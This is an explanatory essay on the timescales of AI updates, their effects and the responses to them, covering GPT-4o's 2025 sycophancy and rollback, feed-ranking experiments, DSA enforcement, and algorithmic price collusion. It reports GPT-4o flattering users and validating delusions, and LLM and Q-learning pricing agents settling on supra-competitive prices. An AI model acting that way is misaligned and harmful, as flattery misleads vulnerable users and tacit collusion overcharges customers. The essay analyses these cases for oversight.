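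Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that they were more concerned about tone and style and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. Perhaps that discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI relied on its good test measurements despite a warning from people.

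### From release to rollback

The update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with a user who complained that ChatGPT had been feeling "very yes-man like lately" (The Star, *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why*, 2025). The word "lately" suggests that the problem started before this update.

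Over the weekend, users exposed GPT-4o's flattery by testing it and posting the results. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and GPT-4o replied that it had potential. Another said they felt like a god and a prophet, and it responded with warm encouragement. Anyone could see the problem from a single screenshot, whereas detecting a small drop in quality takes thousands of cases.

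OpenAI spent those two days watching its data and users' reactions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users were fully back on the old version and that paying users should follow later that day.

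Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the older version, a late-March release known as GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

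The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was in service for only a few days, so these cases cannot simply be blamed on it. They give more reason to worry about the milder flattery that remained through the spring and summer. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside psychiatrists found better at recognising mental health problems.

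After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as flattery or deception, can now block a release even when the A/B results look good.
- Its pre-release checks will include tests for sycophancy, and experts' hands-on impressions will count for more.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

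These changes addressed the failure directly, but the commercial pressure behind it remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave users no notice period. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing GPT-4o conversations reopened in GPT-5.

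Many users objected, and Altman said the next day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on in their work.

Two studies of the #Keep4o protest give some idea of what people had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a workflow built around GPT-4o, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. Roughly a third described at least one of the two. One user called the loss of GPT-4o without notice a huge blow to business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme, and 30% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

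Both studies sampled people who were already protesting, so they cannot show how common such dependence was among all users. OpenAI's usage figures suggest that it was rare. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates how many users were attached to the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

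Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style.

That style was part of what OpenAI had been trying to correct. When users grow attached to a version, the developer may find it hard to withdraw, even if it has known faults, and GPT-4o remained available for another six months. Abrupt improvements also disrupt people who depend on a model, since someone who has spent months learning how to get good results from it has to start again with the next one.

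### Changes that nobody announces

Unlike the flattery, most changes are not obvious. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect them from outside. An API lets other programs use a model. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to several candidate tokens. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare these log probabilities over time.

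The values wobble even when nothing has changed, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. So the researchers average the values for each candidate token i over two periods, giving ā_i(1) and ā_i(2), and then calculate the average gap over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

To test whether S, the gap between the two periods, is unusually large, the method shuffles the samples between the periods many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap at least as big. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning but had trouble with small LoRA adapters. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 algebra questions.

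The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years of monitoring, or a little over one a year per endpoint. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks.

These rates are much lower than Cursor's, but they are weak evidence about ChatGPT because most of these providers are hosting companies that run models developed by others and have less reason to retrain them. A detected change may also come from new hardware or software that no user would notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) continues this line of work, again using only the access an ordinary user has.

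Providers' documentation gives outsiders little help in finding out what changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API on how well they disclose changes after release. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine use dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version a general name currently refers to. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024.

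None of the nine companies publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it is running is the one it tested for safety. The study measures disclosure, so a low score does not mean that a company changes its models often or for the worse. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence.

Customers can partly protect themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that a firm run its own tests on each new version and block any that fail, as careful firms already do with ordinary software. This works only while the provider keeps the old version available. If the provider changes a version without renaming it, the tests cannot catch the change until it is in service.

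Developers sometimes report faults themselves. On 8 August 2025, Willison recorded Altman's explanation that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" the day before because its autoswitcher, which chooses a model for each request, had been broken for part of the day. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. None of these cases required retraining.

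### The chatbots' three times

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. The response times below are measured from the first visible complaints.

| Case | Update interval | Effect lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Hours | Less than a day |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About three months | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | About ten weeks | About a day | Two days to a new system prompt, four to the rollback |
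| GPT-4o's milder flattery, from March 2025 | About ten weeks | Unknown | About five months, until GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Not applicable | Within a day | About a day to the promise of its return |

The effect lags here measure how soon people complained. How soon the flattery changed anyone's decisions or health is unknown.

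## Social media feeds that learn by the minute

Language models that learn from their users every few hours are still unusual, but social media feeds have learned from theirs for years, often faster. A feed is the stream of posts or videos an app shows its user, chosen by a recommendation system. The system predicts how likely the user is to watch, like or share each candidate, then puts the highest-scoring ones first. People's interests can shift within an evening and new posts arrive constantly, so predictions based on last week's clicks soon go out of date.

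### How a click changes later recommendations

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance uses the system in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses. The researchers do not say whether TikTok also uses it.

The model has two kinds of weights. Every user and every video has its own row of numbers, called an embedding, which works as a profile. A neural network shared by all users combines a user's row with a video's row to make a prediction. The rows take up most of the model's several terabytes, but any one click affects only a few of them.

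1. A user likes a cooking video. The action goes into one queue, and a second queue carries the features, which are the facts the model had about the user and the video.
2. A program called the joiner matches the action with its features. Some actions come late, as when someone buys a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk.
3. Training machines read the matched examples as they arrive. They adjust the rows for that user and that video, and nudge the shared network.
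4. About once a minute, the system copies the changed rows to the machines that serve recommendations. It copies the shared network once a day, at a quiet hour such as midnight.

Most recommendations get no click, so the system trains on only a sample of the unclicked ones and corrects for this when it makes predictions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 recommendations get a click and the system keeps a tenth of the other 990. The training data then has 10 clicks to 99 non-clicks, a click rate of about 9%. Multiplying those odds by one tenth gives 10 to 990, which is the true click rate of 1%.

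Copying only the changed rows makes the short interval practical. If 100,000 rows change in a minute and each holds 1,024 numbers, the copy is about 400 megabytes. It also limits catastrophic forgetting, since a change to one user's row doesn't alter anyone else's. But only the rows representing particular users and videos change by the minute, while the general rules for combining them change daily.

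### What shorter intervals gain

Liu and colleagues measured the value of frequent copying on a public dataset of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in pieces, testing the model on each piece before training on it. Smaller pieces stood for shorter intervals between copies. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so guessing scores 50%.

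| Interval between copies | Score with updates | Score without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours rather than not at all gained 0.24 points. Shortening the interval to one hour gained another 0.12, and shortening it to 30 minutes gained 0.02 more. The researchers conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the gains had nearly leveled off by 30 minutes, and they did not simulate a one-minute interval.

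The researchers also ran a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's advertising models. Over seven days, continuous training raised the AUC by 14% to 18% compared with training in batches. The largest gain in the simulation was less than half a percent, and they did not explain the gap or say how old the batch-trained model's data was. The live test is good evidence that fresh data can matter a great deal, but it did not compare updating every minute with updating every hour, so the case for updating every minute depends on the much smaller simulated gains.

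### How soon a new feed changes its users

A higher AUC means better predictions of what people will click, but better predictions do not necessarily change what people think. The main experiments on feeds and political opinion changed which posts the ranking system favoured rather than how often it learned, so they measure how soon people respond to a different feed.

The largest experiment took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Their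 political attitudes did not measurably change.

Two related experiments on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which slightly reduced people's knowledge of the news. The other, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

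A much shorter experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a change. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 people who installed a browser extension. Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. A post with at least four of these kinds counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts down for some participants and adding them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

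The day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance, and the true effects could be anywhere from near zero to more than four degrees. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Short surveys within the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the final survey. It is not known whether the change in warmth lasted.

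In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

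Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ.) Of those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

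| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, summer 2023 | X, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Newest posts first | Algorithm on or off | Hostile posts moved down or added |
| Time before the main survey | About six weeks | Seven weeks | One week |
| Feelings about the other party | No measurable change | No measurable change | About two degrees |
| Views on policy and current events | No measurable change | More conservative after switching on | Not tested |

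### Why the experiments disagree

The experiment with the shortest treatment was the only one to change feelings about the other party, so length alone cannot explain the pattern. The 2020 experiments were also large enough to detect an effect the size of Piccardi's two degrees. The blogger tecunningham (2023) puts their margin of error at about 0.03 standard deviations. He also notes that Americans' affective polarization, the gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other, has grown by about 25 degrees, or 1.1 standard deviations, in 40 years. By that conversion, two degrees is roughly 0.09 standard deviations, three times the margin of error.

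A more likely reason is that the researchers changed different things. Putting the newest posts first changes a feed in several ways at once. On Facebook, some of those changes probably worked against each other, since people saw more politics but less abuse. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts, cutting it by 91% in one group.

The results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Most people's party loyalty and dislike of the other side are long-standing, whereas their opinion about a recent court case may be only weeks old. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or affective polarization, in agreement with the 2020 experiments. If they had asked only about those two outcomes, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect.

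They also suggest why switching the algorithm off did so little. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Those feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Almost everyone in the 2020 experiments had presumably used the algorithmic feed for years, so removing it left them with the accounts it had led them to follow. Users got the older chatbot back within days when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, but withdrawing a feed algorithm does not restore its users' old lists of accounts.

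This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the rest in ways that also make them easier to influence, and only about 1,200 of them took part. The researchers add that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Such changes are nearly certain when the software keeps learning, so the feed in week seven was probably slightly different from the feed in week one.

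None of these studies lasted long enough to rule out a slow build-up. Polarization grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, an average of about 0.003 every six weeks, which is a tenth of the 2020 experiments' margin of error. Even if Facebook had caused all of that growth, turning off its ranking for six weeks might have had an effect too small to measure. tecunningham estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. But he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarization had been rising for two decades before social media existed and, between 1996 and 2012, rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

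### When everyone's feed changes at once

An experiment that changes one person's feed does not affect what that person's friends, newspapers and politicians post. When a company changes its ranking for everyone, it also gives people a reason to post different things. If politicians then write angrier posts, users in the control group see them too, so comparing the two groups does not reveal the effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the 2020 experiments. Its survey found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by an engagement-based ranking than after reading the newest tweets.

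In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would change every user's feed to favour posts that started conversations among friends and family, and to show fewer posts from publishers. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described leaked internal documents on the results. Under the new scoring, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30, so a post that started an argument could easily outrank one that people quietly enjoyed. Facebook's researchers also recorded complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team said the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, though this was the team's estimate rather than a count.

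Publishers' traffic is easier to measure. The online magazine Slate reported that Facebook sent it 87% less traffic in May 2018 than in January 2017. That comparison starts a year before the new ranking, so the announcement cannot explain all of the fall. The loss of readers also does not show that Slate wrote different articles. LittleThings, a publisher of cheerful stories that relied heavily on Facebook, closed within two months of the announcement. Its chief executive blamed the new ranking for the loss of about three quarters of its unpaid Facebook traffic, but this explanation is his recollection, and a struggling company may have had other problems.

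This is good evidence that a ranking change can hurt a business that depends on the feed within weeks. The evidence that it changed what parties and publishers produced is weaker. Researchers could get better evidence by counting the negative posts on the same parties' pages before and after January 2018, and comparing them with what those parties posted elsewhere.

### Oversight under the Digital Services Act

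The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and limit the risks their services create. The European Commission enforces it and can fine a company up to 6% of its annual revenue. On 19 February 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, the proceedings cover the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed keeps offering more of whatever a user has just watched.

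Two years later, in February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommendations and features such as endless scrolling (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The finding on rabbit holes followed on 6 November. The Commission explained that repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

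The rabbit-hole finding came 991 days after the case opened. A system that copied its changes every minute, as Monolith does, would have updated itself about 1.4 million times by then. A regulator that can change what the system learns from does not have to examine each version. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on preferences that users state, and test its algorithm regularly, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. Cursor fixed its assistant's habit of asking needless questions in a similar way, by rewriting the reward. A rule about signals would apply to every later version, though somebody would still have to check that TikTok followed it.

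TikTok calls the European Commission's findings that its video feeds violate EU digital rules "fundamentally inaccurate". Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* reports that the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. TikTok had already added a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers it ineffective.

Long cases are common under the DSA. By early December 2026 the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to survive in court. Even in a case that ended in agreement, Meta promised simpler tools for reporting illegal content only about 13 months after a preliminary finding, and it has four more months to introduce them (TechCentral.ie's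 *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*). That case involved changes to menus, which are much easier to specify and check than changes to a ranking.

The DSA also requires yearly audits by outside firms. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors for this reason. Deloitte excluded seven risks at the online shop Shein, which partly concerned how Shein explains its recommendations and lets users change them. The auditors say they cannot see confidential information that regulators hold. So the practices that worry regulators most can go without an independent audit for as long as the investigation lasts.

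### The feeds' three times

The update interval in Monolith is about a minute for users' and videos' rows and a day for the shared network.

The effect lag is at most a week for feelings about the other party and at most seven weeks for views on current events and for the accounts people follow. These upper limits depend on when the researchers ran their final surveys. For organisations, the closure of LittleThings suggests a lag of less than two months. How long political parties took to change their posts is unknown.

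The Commission reached a preliminary finding on TikTok's recommendations in November 2026, two years and eight months after the case began. This response lag excludes any time between the first harm and the start of the case. By early December, the Commission had not announced a final decision.

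## Pricing software that learns to charge more

Pricing software has to learn from competitors as well as customers, and the competitors' own software may be learning at the same time. If two shops' programs both find that price cuts never raise profits for long, customers could pay more even though nobody at either shop planned it. Economists call this algorithmic collusion.

Competition law mostly targets agreements. It bans cartels, in which sellers agree to keep prices high, but usually leaves alone tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by watching and responding to each other. This is partly because tacit collusion is very hard for people, though it might be easier for software.

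### How Q-learning sets a price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market where two firms sell similar products. Each firm has its own pricing program, which starts with no information about customers. The programs can use prices from the previous period but cannot communicate with each other. Both use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning.

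A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the two prices the firms charged last time, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The number in each cell, called Q, estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. The program usually picks the price with the highest number in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, to learn about options it would otherwise ignore, but it does this less often over time.

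After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is 0.95, so profit loses 5% of its value with each period of delay.

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78, and one program's table lists 6.60 as the value of cutting to 1.62 and 6.46 as the value of staying at 1.78. The program cuts its price and earns a profit of 0.355, but the rival responds, and the best value in the next row is only 6.20. The value of the cut falls to 0.85 × 6.60 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.55. If the same thing happens each time, that value drops below 6.46 after four attempts, and the program stops cutting its price.

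### The prices the programs reached

Each unit costs 1 to make. If both firms chose their best price for a single period, they would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and earn more profit. By the end of training, the programs had captured between 70% and 90% of that extra profit, depending on their learning settings. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85%. A typical price was 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive level. The figure was 64% when three firms competed and 56% when four did.

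The programs might have charged high prices only because they had failed to learn. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one period and then let both carry on. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for instance from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then returned to the old price, mostly within five to seven periods.

In over 95% of cases, the program that cut its price ended up worse off. At the prices in the example above, the cut raises its profit from 0.323 to 0.355 for one period. If both firms then charge about 1.54, each earns about 0.25, so the program loses more than twice as much in one period of low prices as it gained from the cut.

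Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that had no memory of past prices or gave no weight to future profit. A program without memory cannot respond to a rival's price cut with one of its own, and the prospect of such a response does not deter a program that ignores future profit. Most of the extra profit disappeared in both cases, which suggests that the high prices depended on the programs taking each other's likely reactions into account.

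### Punishment or habit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, doubt that the programs were punishing anything. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and stopped all learning before testing. The high prices appeared again, and so did the response to a price cut. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival also responded with a lower price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A program protecting a cartel would have little reason to punish a competitor for charging more.

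Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in about nine out of ten pairs of programs, every possible starting point led back to the same long-run prices. Calvano and colleagues had found almost the same thing in 92% of their sessions, and concluded that the programs had learned to restore cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead see a mechanical return to a habit. The two studies largely agree on what the programs do, and on this point they disagree about what to call it.

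The two papers disagree more about whether a competitor could exploit the programs. Calvano and colleagues say there is very little scope for this, because on average each program earned within 0.2% of the best it could do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that calculation as considering only a change to one price followed by a return to the learned behaviour. They worked out the best complete plan against each program, which can keep undercutting for as long as that is profitable, and found that it would earn 17.5% more. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour settled, as in the original study, which is the fairer comparison but a small sample.

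If they are right, prices stay high only because neither program has tried the right series of cuts, which a real firm with a good analyst might find. Algorithmic collusion then looks less stable than the original study suggested, but it still harms customers, who pay the high price until someone finds those cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical study, also concludes that Q-learning can produce high prices with or without punishment.

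How far the programs raise prices above the competitive level seems to depend on how long they train. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 100 possible prices instead of 15 but kept the amount of training the same, prices ended only 24% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, down from 64%. Calvano and colleagues also tried 100 prices, and their programs still earned 70% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. The two measures differ, but 24% of the price gap is worth only about 37% of the extra profit, so most of the disagreement remains. It probably arises because Calvano and colleagues let their programs train until they settled. Prices stayed above the competitive level in both studies.

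### How long 850,000 periods would take

Calvano and colleagues treated a pair of programs as settled once neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods. With learning settings in the middle of the range they tried, settling took 850,000 periods on average. How long that is in real time depends on how often a firm changes its price. The 85% figure comes from a different test, in which the programs kept experimenting for longer.

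| One price every | Time for 850,000 periods |
|---|---|
| Day | 2,327 years |
| Hour | 97 years |
| Five minutes | 8 years |
| Minute | 19 months |
| Second | 10 days |

A firm cannot shorten the time its pricing program needs to learn just by changing prices faster. The program learns from the profit each price brings, so each price has to last long enough for customers to respond. A shop that sells 20 kettles a day would learn almost nothing from a price that lasted one second. Trading algorithms are different because they can go through millions of transactions in days.

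Profits start to rise well before the programs settle. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first, which takes a few seconds of computing time. But each program learns to coordinate with the particular program it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs kept learning and recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. If this recovery takes 40,000 periods, it would last four weeks for programs that set a price every minute, but 110 years for programs that set one every day.

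Algorithms that learn faster could remove more of the limit. Q-learning updates one estimate at a time, so a poor result at a price of 1.62 does not change its estimates for 1.58 or 1.66. Programs that update their estimates for neighbouring prices together should need far fewer periods to learn, though Calvano and colleagues did not test any. Some programs may also not need to relearn with each new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a study in which programs that saw only their own last price kept prices high even when paired with programs they had not trained with.

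### Language models that need no practice

A language model's training gives it a good deal of information about business before it sets its first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's prices in the same simulated market. Each period, the model received the results of the last 100 periods and its notes from the period before, then wrote new notes and set a price. Its weights never changed, so everything it learned from the market was in this text.

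The researchers tested two prompts, running each 21 times for 300 periods. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that instruction, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, and the agents could not communicate. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher with the prompt that repeated the profit instruction, where some runs ended with prices above what a monopolist would charge.

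In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test of the profit-focused prompt with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and again found high prices. The test used the same market as Calvano and colleagues, so the prices can be compared with theirs.

| Who sets the prices | Average price |
|---|---|
| Competitive firms | 1.47 |
| GPT-4, told that undercutting sells more | 1.69 |
| Q-learning programs, in the 2026 replication | 1.78 |
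| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 |
| A monopolist | 1.92 |

The language models reached these prices within 250 periods, so the time needed to learn is mostly no longer a limit. 250 periods take about eight months if the software sets one price a day, or ten days if it sets one an hour.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the models kept prices high partly because they feared a price war. To test this, they rewound the runs to an early period, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price. The price rose by 0.039 on average. This effect is real but small compared with the 0.2 to 0.3 by which the models exceeded the competitive price, so other causes must matter too. The models also retaliated only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, a model with the profit-focused prompt cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period.

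Competition might lead firms away from the prompt that keeps prices highest. When the researchers gave the two firms different prompts, the firm whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm using the other prompt would have a reason to switch if it noticed this. But prices stayed above the competitive level even when the prompts differed.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several products to sell also divided up the markets between them. Real markets have more sellers, changing costs and managers who step in, so these experiments cannot predict an actual price rise. But airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. A merchant who asks the model beforehand may be falsely reassured, since ChatGPT's reply to the researchers was that it would not help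 them collude.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Firms rarely disclose when they adopt such software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from the prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in signs of automated pricing. If a station changes its price five times a day for two years and then suddenly switches to ten, it probably began using software at that point, though a new manager could have the same effect. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

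| Local market | Effect of adoption on profit margins |
|---|---|
| One station | None |
| Two or three stations, not all with software | None |
| Two or three stations, all with software | Higher margins |

The published summary of the study gives the direction of these effects but not their size or how soon they appeared. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave preliminary estimates of a 9% rise for stations with local competitors and a 28% rise in two-station markets where both had adopted the software.

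Stations don't adopt pricing software at random. One might buy it because a nearby rival is about to close, which would raise its margins even without the software. To address this, the researchers used adoption by brands' headquarters. When a head office introduces software across the country, its stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons that have little to do with their local rivals.

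This works only if the head office changed nothing else that affects margins. If it had also negotiated cheaper fuel, for example, margins would have risen even at stations with no competitors and at those whose rivals had not adopted the software. The study found no increase at either group of stations. This pattern is the best reason to believe that the software affected competition.

The German result does not prove that the software learned to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that fast automated pricing can raise prices without any collusive strategy. If a station's software matches every price cut within minutes, its rival gains few customers by cutting. Their model also implies that one firm's better technology can raise everyone's prices, which does not fit the German result for markets where only one station adopted the software. The model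 fits better where every station did.

The stations' software might also have favoured high prices from the start. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as the supplier of software that German stations widely adopted. If local rivals bought the same product, its designers' choices could have raised margins even if the software learned nothing at the stations. Plain Q-learning from scratch is practically ruled out, because 850,000 periods would take 233 years at ten price changes a day. The delay between adoption and higher margins would help distinguish these explanations, since faster reactions should raise margins almost at once, while learning should take longer.

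### RealPage and the laws of 2025

The main American case about pricing software concerns shared data rather than programs that learn to collude on their own. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to help their competitors set rents. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

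In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage has to stop using non-public data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents. It admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued.

Renters brought a separate case against RealPage and dozens of landlords. In October 2026, another federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose (2026), *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), say the settlements cover people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny the allegations, and the court did not rule on them. A legal expert said the deal was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing, so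 more cases may follow (Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Two states also changed their laws in October 2025. New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents between competitors, starting in December. California's law applies to every industry and took effect in January 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and pressuring another business to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends.

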